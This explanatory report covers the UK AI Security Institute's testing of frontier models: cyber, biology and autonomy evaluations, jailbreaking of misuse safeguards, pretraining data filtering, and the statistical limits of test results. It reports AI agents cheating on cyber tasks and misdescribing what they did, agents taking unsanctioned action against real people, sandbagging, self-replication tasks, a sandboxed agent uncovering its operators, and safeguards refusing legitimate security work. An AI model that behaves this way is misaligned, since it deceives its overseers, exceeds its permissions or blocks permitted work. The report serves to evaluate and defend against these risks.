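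The lower figure comes from 70 of the narrow cyber tasks, which AISI chose to compare models over time. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar result with its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The upper figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

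The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fits the headline range less well. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks but more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI gives less weight to cyber ranges like this one because it has only a few of them.

Open models were also much cheaper to run. A range attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would help if the model sometimes succeeded by luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

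The estimate describes how long open models took to match closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. AISI acknowledged that it does not predict how soon open models will match the larger jump in April 2026. An early indication came later in July, when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

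That was little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, but Kimi K3's average performance suggests a larger gap. It completed an average of 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16 and far below the 28.5 that the strongest American models averaged. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The strongest models achieved the most serious type of attack on about 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

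### Chemistry and biology

For chemical and biological weapons, AISI tests models on the kinds of help an untrained person would need: scientific knowledge, workable laboratory instructions (called protocols) and advice when an experiment goes wrong. The table shows the main tests in the Trends Report. The expert scores come mostly from people with PhDs in relevant subjects.

| Test | What the model does | Expert score | Best models by late 2025 |
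|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Answers over 280 open-ended questions | 38% | About 60% above the experts' score |
| Chemistry questions | Answers over 280 open-ended questions | 48% | Behind the biology result but rising quickly |
| Troubleshooting | Diagnoses problems with experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Up to almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Troubleshooting with images | Gives advice based on pictures from the lab | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above the experts since mid-2025 |
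| Protocol writing | Writes detailed instructions for an experiment | – | Feasible protocols since late 2024 |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. A biology score 60% above the experts' 38% is about 61%, so the models still got many questions wrong. The experts' scores are low because AISI made the questions difficult.

Open-ended answers have no flag to check, so other AI models do much of the grading. For protocols, two models grade each answer on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. A model might give a high score to instructions that sound right but would fail in practice, so AISI had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory, where they proved feasible.

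AISI runs uplift studies to test more directly whether a model would help a beginner, since a model that beats experts on written questions might not. These studies compare people who have a model with people who don't. In one, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, a standard technique in virology. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

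The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it does not mean that people with a model were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would put the group with a model at about 54%. The effect is still large, but it concerns writing a protocol rather than carrying it out.

There is less published evidence on practical work. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding may partly reflect differences between the novices, since careful, persistent people probably ask more questions and also do better work.

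AISI also tests how much of the scientific work an agent can do alone. In one test, agents had to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA often used in genetic engineering. By 2025 they could find the information they needed online from general instructions, but they struggled to produce a complete design. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information about them. If they can, a developer gains less by restricting who may use the original tool.

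### Persuasion and fraud

To test persuasion, AISI measured participants' views on political issues before and after a conversation with a model. Larger models changed people's views more, but additional training in persuasion had a bigger effect than size did. With that training, small open models could rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

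The Trends Report found less sign of harm in ordinary use. In an AISI study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used an internet search improved their knowledge by almost the same amount. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot answering a voter's questions is not usually trying to change the voter's mind.

AISI's testing for criminal misuse is more recent. In 2026 it published a way to measure how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

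### Autonomy

The autonomy tests cover simplified AI research, simplified self-replication (in which a model copies itself to other computers), and general skills that more dangerous abilities depend on. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

AISI tests self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering the stages a model would have to complete: obtaining its own weights, getting computing power, copying itself there and keeping the copy running. The Trends Report tracked 11 of these evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at the early stages, such as getting computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping the copy running.

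A score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of escaping, because a model would have to complete every stage in turn without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Weaker results at the later stages would lower that figure, and retries would raise it. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents, but these scores are from 2025, and the jump in cyber results since then suggests that newer models would do better.

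RepliBench measures what a model can do when told to, not whether it would try unprompted. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That is now out of date, since AISI reported in 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action both in simulations and against real people.

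AISI has also begun to test whether agents can escape a sandbox, which matters for its own safety as well as for judging the models. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for this ability. The following month it described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

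## How it tests safeguards against misuse

A developer may still sell a model that scores highly on these tests to the general public, relying on safeguards to keep most customers away from its dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models on AISI's cyber tasks, in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document that sets out the model's tests and risks, described its safeguards as the company's strongest set. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, also with safeguards to match its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) classed the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

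The safety of a release like this depends on its safeguards. AISI has found a way past them in every system it has tested, so it assesses how much effort an attacker would need to do the same.

Developers usually combine several kinds of safeguard. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate monitoring models, often called classifiers, that block dangerous answers before the user sees them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind vet users who want more advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some developers also reward outsiders who report ways to bypass the safeguards.

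### What AISI measures

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. This makes it much more useful to an attacker, because someone trying to make a weapon, for example, would have many questions.

AISI's main measure is how long an expert takes to find a strong universal jailbreak. A strong jailbreak reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give, so a method that makes the model's answers much worse doesn't count.

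AISI usually reports the time taken, the type of misuse and a general description of the attack. Its Trends Report omits the names of the models and the details of the methods, so readers can see that protection differs between companies but not which company has the weaker product.

Expert time measures the skilled labour an attack requires, not the risk it poses. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own specialists. It also warns that getting a model to answer does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The developer's policies define which answers are forbidden, so a safeguard could do well on the test even if those policies allowed something dangerous.

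AISI has tried to make this kind of testing more systematic. In February 2025, its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposed five principles that together form a step-by-step plan for an evaluation. In May, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gave an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence includes a figure such as "seven hours", someone still has to argue that seven hours of expert work is enough to deter the people who might misuse the model.

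### Attack, repair and retest

AISI attacks a developer's safeguards, confidentially reports its findings, and attacks again once the developer has made changes. Software companies have long handled security flaws in a similar way, and in September 2025 AISI and the NCSC published a study of how far those practices suit AI safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts that month of what the cycle achieved. AISI's work with OpenAI covered everything from single answers to the finished product. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed configuration faults that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI fixed these faults and used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and measure how well they resisted attack.

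According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger by the end. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but they took sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, but it would probably have noticed an ordinary customer doing the same thing and eventually banned them. The time experts need to break a closed system can therefore understate how well it is protected, because it doesn't account for the risk of getting caught. That risk is greatest for the person who develops the attack, since someone who copied a finished method would probably set off fewer warnings.

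Anthropic had AISI and CAISI test its Constitutional Classifiers, the monitoring system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They tested several versions before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued to find weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address that whole class of weakness. The testers also built software that automatically improves weak jailbreaks, and Anthropic was still using the results to strengthen its defences when it published its account.

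Anthropic gave the testers its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. An outsider would normally see only whether an attack had worked. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI's inside access revealed failures that malicious users would find much harder to discover. This access makes the testing more useful for fixing safeguards, but it makes the number of flaws AISI finds a poor guide to how many a criminal would find.

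The two accounts are good evidence that the testing led to repairs, but weaker evidence of how much safer the products became, because neither company published how long experts needed to get past the safeguards before and after the changes. Anthropic also does not separate AISI's findings from CAISI's. Both companies chose what to disclose and had an interest in showing that the work had gone well.

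At least once in 2026, AISI could not complete the last step of the cycle. Its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including some in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and there is no equivalent figure for the final one.

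### What the tests have found

The best-known result in the Trends Report is a comparison of two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. In its press release, the UK government called this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

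That wording makes the result sound more general than it is. AISI compared only two models, and only on biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended types. The expert beat the first model with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. No known method was enough to beat the second model, so the expert had to invent one. The second model was clearly better protected, but the factor of 40 partly reflects how much attackers already knew about the first.

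The strength of safeguards also varied widely between companies. Even among models released at about the same time, simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its products get the best ones.

The same model can be well protected against one type of misuse and poorly protected against another. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. A company that advertises strong safeguards may therefore be describing only the narrow area where it has invested most. The six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 suggest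 that at least one developer has since put serious effort into cyber safeguards as well, although the tests were different and the times are only roughly comparable.

Cyber misuse is difficult to block because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified Hugging Face's investigative work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Expert time doesn't measure this problem, because a safeguard that refused every question about security would be very hard to jailbreak but useless to the people who defend networks.

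More capable models do not automatically have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Improving a model without improving its defences may even make it easier to attack, for instance if the model understands a language that its monitor does not.

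In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software does more of the searching for jailbreaks, expert hours become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are, and the cost of computing and the number of warnings an attack sets off matter more.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the model running on its developer's computers. People who download an open-weight model can cheaply train it to stop refusing and leave out the monitoring software. The developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models took about as little time to break as those on the less well-defended closed models.

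Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion after testing several open-weight models for biological risks. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, described removing the safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). She pointed out that getting information is only a small step towards an attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release a biological agent.

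If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, strong safeguards on a new closed model delay public access to a given cyber capability by only about that long. AISI still thinks the delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare.

The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology with dangerous uses. Their models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge. AISI, which took part in the research, reported that filtering could be over ten times as effective against this kind of tampering as defences added after training.

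That was a large improvement on a very low starting point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that undoing the filtering in the earlier study would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

Researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere tested filtering in specialised biological models. One type, the protein language model, learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Such models help scientists understand and design proteins, but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights and rarely add safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* examined notable models and found safeguards on 95% of frontier language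 models but only 1.4% of other biological AI models.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries), and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). They tested the models on three tasks: filling in missing amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

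Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins (confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much for other proteins. The losses varied by virus family. In one of the largest models, retroviruses accounted for over three-quarters of the loss on the missing amino acids task, while some other virus families showed almost no change on predicting mutations.

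When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the removed proteins, the models recovered almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. An attacker would also need some skill in training models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

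The study has several limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used one model design, and their tests measured how well the models predicted things about viral proteins, not whether they could help anyone cause harm. Longer training might make filtering more effective, and there may be ways to undo it with less computing. Recovery also took more computing in larger models, and the largest needed three to six times as much as the next largest. Filtering might therefore become a serious obstacle in much bigger models, but specialised biological models are small by the standards of frontier AI.

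Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who can use the models or obtain the data. Their results offer some support for controlling data, because the models mostly needed examples from a virus family to predict that family's proteins well. But a developer can withhold only its own model and training set, and much of the data an attacker would need is already in public databases.

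## How much a test result proves

Many of AISI's headline results come from only a few attempts. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12. Simple statistics can estimate how much chance may have raised or lowered these numbers. They can't correct for the harder problem, which is that a test can differ from the situation people care about.

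### What ten attempts can show

If each attempt is like tossing a weighted coin, with the same chance of success every time, ten attempts give only a rough idea of what a model's chance is. A 95% confidence interval is the range of chances that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method for finding it rules out any chance so low that the model would do this well or better less than 2.5% of the time, and any chance so high that it would do this badly or worse less than 2.5% of the time.

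The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. A true rate of 45% is well within both intervals, so the results do not establish that the newer checkpoint was more reliable.

Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, so it helps to compare the two results directly. Together, the checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, luck alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. One news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, wrote that the earlier version had "managed just 3 of 10", which suggests a clearer improvement than the numbers support.

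The checkpoints may still differ. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need around 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A few runs are enough when the gap is very large. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth), as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol had made only five attempts, two equally able models would split this cleanly by luck only about once in 6,000 times. The result is weaker evidence of how reliable the Astra models are. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so a model that fails one run in four could still have got a perfect score.

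### A clean record and the rule of three

Testers hope never to see some of the most important failures, such as a monitor letting through instructions for making a weapon. If they run many trials and see none, the failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero.

A short calculation shows how high it could be. Call the chance of failure in one trial p. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible value of p is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

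(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The table applies the rule to different numbers of trials. The last column uses $168 per trial, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures per million uses at that rate | Cost of the trials |
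|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | $5,040 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $504,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $50.4 million |

Testers can put 300,000 short questions to a chatbot fairly easily, but 300,000 long agent runs would take more than 500 years one after another, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours per run. Even spread over a thousand machines, they would take about six months.

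The rule also assumes that future uses will resemble the trials. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but an attacker looks for the rare request that works and then repeats it. A monitor that stopped 300 typical attacks could fail every time against a new one. Expert time, AISI's main measure of safeguards, is more useful here because experts can invent new attacks.

### Why real trials are not independent

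The calculations above treat runs as independent, like tosses of a coin. But runs of an AI test usually have a lot in common, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

Repeated attempts at one task are the simplest case. Five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks make 480 runs. If a model scored 50% and all the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. But if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the four extra attempts at each task add no information. The 480 runs then give only as much information as 96, and the margin of error for estimating the model's performance on other tasks of the same kind is about 10 points. In 2025 AISI introduced HiBayES, a statistical framework that accounts for this kind of structure in evaluation data.

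A fault in the setup affects every run. All 23 of the Astra models' successes on Zero Energy began from the head start that the configuration mistake gave them. Another hundred runs on the same network would have had the same fault.

Runs can also influence one another. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in July, and that later agents used things an earlier one had left behind. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests because of the incident, then announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing.

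Those 122 runs are weak evidence of how often agents do this in general. Nine of the ten runs in which it happened involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most of the 19 actions that AISI counted came from a single sustained line of activity. An estimate of about 4% to 15% of runs would be valid only if the runs were independent. AISI did not try to estimate how likely the behaviour would be in other settings.

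Even perfectly independent runs support predictions only about similar tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a tester can predict statistically how a model will do on further tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. The problem grows with the size of the system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies evaluations, says that each step from a single model to a whole product to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

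### Success proves more than failure

One legitimate success at breaking into a network proves that a model can do so under those conditions. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which proves that it can break into that network but leaves its reliability very uncertain.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or it may fail by chance. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row in about 35% of cases, but an attacker who made 50 attempts with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

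Poor elicitation may also have hidden what the model can do. The difference between measured and actual ability is called the elicitation gap. AISI spent two weeks working on one model's scaffold and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, which gives an idea of the size of the gap, though only for that model and those tasks. Better tools can make a bigger difference. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that in a 2024 test, an Anthropic model with access to bioinformatics software matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Testing it without the software might have made it look less capable.

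The computing budget also limits what a test result proves. With the security company Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need to give recent models a large number of tokens to understand their cyber abilities. It later found that raising the token limit also changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A model that fails a test because it runs out of tokens might have finished with more.

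A model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when testers have tried harder to make it succeed. If several skilled teams have given a model good tools, a large budget and many attempts, and it still makes no progress, it probably lacks the ability. A developer whose safety case relies on a model's inability therefore needs to show how hard the testers tried. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 to make that effort more systematic. Testers still cannot rule out that a method nobody has thought of yet would work.

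Successful results need checking too, because a model that solves a task by a forbidden shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. All five models that AISI checked in July 2026 tried to break the rules of its cyber tasks in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

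A legitimate success also proves only what the model did. Help Net Security reported that the models on Zero Energy had a narrow goal, to recover one administrator's stored password data, and that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. That help could be greater than the score implies if a person can get the model past the points where it gets stuck, but it could also be smaller. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, gives an example from software work in which METR ran a randomised trial and found that developers who used AI tools took longer to finish their tasks, although people had expected the tools to save time.

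### The model tested and the model released

Developers keep changing a model until they release it, and often afterwards, so pre-deployment testing usually examines an unfinished version. In November 2025, for example, AISI reported on how a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 behaved. Further training could make the final model more capable or change how it behaves. Readers can therefore confidently apply a result only to the version AISI tested, unless the developer shows that later changes were minor.

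The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. As AISI cautioned, the Zero Energy runs do not show how the models perform in public use, because the models' cyber safeguards were off. An ordinary business can learn little from them about what a customer with a normal account could do.

A model can also become more useful after release, which can turn an accurate test result into an underestimate. Without changing the weights, someone may write a better scaffold, connect the model to new tools or find a better way to instruct it. Falling prices also let users buy more attempts for the same money. If the weights are open, users can train the model further.

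Retesting would catch some of these gains, but it competes with testing new models. AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. That is a sensible way to look for new dangers, but older models get less attention just as people are learning to get more out of them.

Testers are also short of time before a release. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so one machine could complete only seven runs of that length in a fortnight. Extra machines would allow more runs, but skilled people would still have to check what happened in each one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that faster release cycles could leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result. A developer can therefore weaken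 the evidence by setting a short testing period, even if it withholds nothing.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poorer guide to ordinary use if a model can tell when it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. The agent OpenClaw worked out that it was running at AISI, which showed how much a model can learn about its surroundings even when testers try to hide them.

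The main worry in tests of ability is that a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging adds to the doubt about failures because the model may be hiding a skill. It doesn't cast doubt on successes that testers have properly checked, such as a confirmed break-in to a network. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret because they can overstate or understate how well a model normally behaves. A model that knows people are watching might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or it might break a rule because it thinks nothing is at stake. After the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

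OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some evidence that the second kind of error happens. OpenAI compared how its models behaved in tests and in real use. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since people tend to expect better behaviour under observation, and suggested that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for.

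Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. This is one company's study of its own models, and the pattern may not hold for other companies' models or for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also warned that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

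### More runs, closer reading and repetition

More runs make a result more precise, but they reduce only the error due to chance. A thousand runs with a poor scaffold will measure precisely how the model performs with that scaffold, but not how it could perform with a better one.

Finding the other errors usually means reading transcripts, which can show whether a model lacked the skill, ran out of tokens, hit a fault in the setup or took a forbidden shortcut. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected rule-breaking has inflated those results, but a reviewer cannot count the cases that everybody missed. Asking the models is not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit to breaking the rules and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

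The work is expensive. Chen and colleagues, some of them AISI researchers, point out that evaluators now have to examine everything an agent did as well as the final result. Agents produce far too much text for people to read it all, so evaluators use other AI models to search it. Those models also make mistakes and need testing. Checking cannot always make a result usable. For example, AISI reported that rule-breaking had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

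A second team that repeats a test may find errors in the scoring or setup that the first team would keep making. If the second team reaches a similar answer with different tasks and a different scaffold, the conclusion no longer depends on one institute's choices. CAISI provided this kind of check when it ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 about as far behind the frontier as AISI had. AISI keeps its most sensitive tasks secret, which makes such checks harder, although it can share the tasks privately with other governments. After the July incident, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review.

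AISI can also redesign a test once it knows what went wrong. In the next version of Zero Energy, it plans to isolate the network better and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. AISI should then be able to measure the ability to get into the network separately from the ability to move through it, which the first version mixed together.

### Reading a score as a lower bound

Because success proves more than failure, AISI presents its strongest results as minimums. Calling the Zero Energy results a minimum is reasonable, but only for performance under the conditions of the test. The models could do worse against a well-defended bank.

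Lower bounds are less useful for comparing models. Suppose AISI shows that one model can solve at least 40% of a set of tasks and another at least 60%. With better elicitation, the first might reach 70% and the second only 65%, which would reverse their order. Testing both the same way helps, but not if one gains more from a larger budget or better tools.

Trends have the same weakness, because they compare models of different ages. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported AISI's May warning that no single benchmark result precisely measures capability, and that its evidence could not show how the rate of progress would change. By December AISI sounded more confident. It called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post. The Zero Energy results support the claim that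 progress has been fast, but they are much weaker evidence about future progress. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy shows how hard that is to judge.

A test result gives a lower bound on what a model can do. That is enough to justify a warning once a model does something dangerous, but it is weaker grounds for reassurance, because whether a model is safe to release depends on the most it can do.

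## How findings reach developers, ministers and the public

AISI must rely on others to act on its warnings by repairing the model, changing the policy or protecting the network. It reaches them through confidential reports to developers, briefings inside government and its own publications, and it gives each audience a different amount of detail.

### What the developer learns

Developers learn the most from AISI's tests, and usually learn it first. AISI reports weaknesses to them privately, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described changing their safeguards as a result. These reports are most useful before release. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

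A finding may also appear in the model's system card. The developer writes the card, so it decides whether to mention AISI's work, which results to include and how to describe them. AISI can publish its own account.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer of 28 April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". He did not say how many of those models had changed. The public evidence supports a narrower claim, because the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic documented were mainly to the filters, monitors and rules around their models, and Anthropic made some of its repairs after release.

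Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing the annual report of the science department AISI was then part of. That is more specific than "tangible changes", but the count does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

### What ministers and security agencies learn

Narayan said in a written answer of March 2026 that AISI works with the "national security community". The two share information with each other. In its 2024 account of its early work, AISI argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. Such tests may be impossible to publish in full, because the questions could reveal what the security agencies know.

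The NCSC is the most visible official user of AISI's work. The two bodies have worked together on Zero Energy and on vulnerability reporting, and AISI has published work shared with the NCSC on using frontier AI for cyber defence. AISI's tests can measure whether a model is able to break into a network, but not whether anyone has used one to do so. The NCSC may learn that later, because it receives reports of real attacks.

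AISI has had a short route to the prime minister from the start. It originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times report also carried by The Star in Malaysia. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". He was relying, at least in part, on what the companies chose to tell him. AISI gives a prime minister technical advice from people who do not sell the models, although they still need the companies' cooperation for testing.

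### Who decides what becomes public

AISI publishes blog posts, research papers and the Frontier AI Trends Report, which it wrote partly to promote "a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". It withholds its most sensitive tasks and, in the Trends Report, the names of the models whose safeguards it broke. AISI appears to make most of these choices itself, although an unpublished agreement could give a developer some say.

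Ministers also withhold information. In October 2026 Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the announcement did not name every model under evaluation, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

The prime minister can also decide whether to release the advice he receives. 10 Downing Street said that Burnham had asked AISI to publish its November 2026 letter, and his office also posted the letter online.

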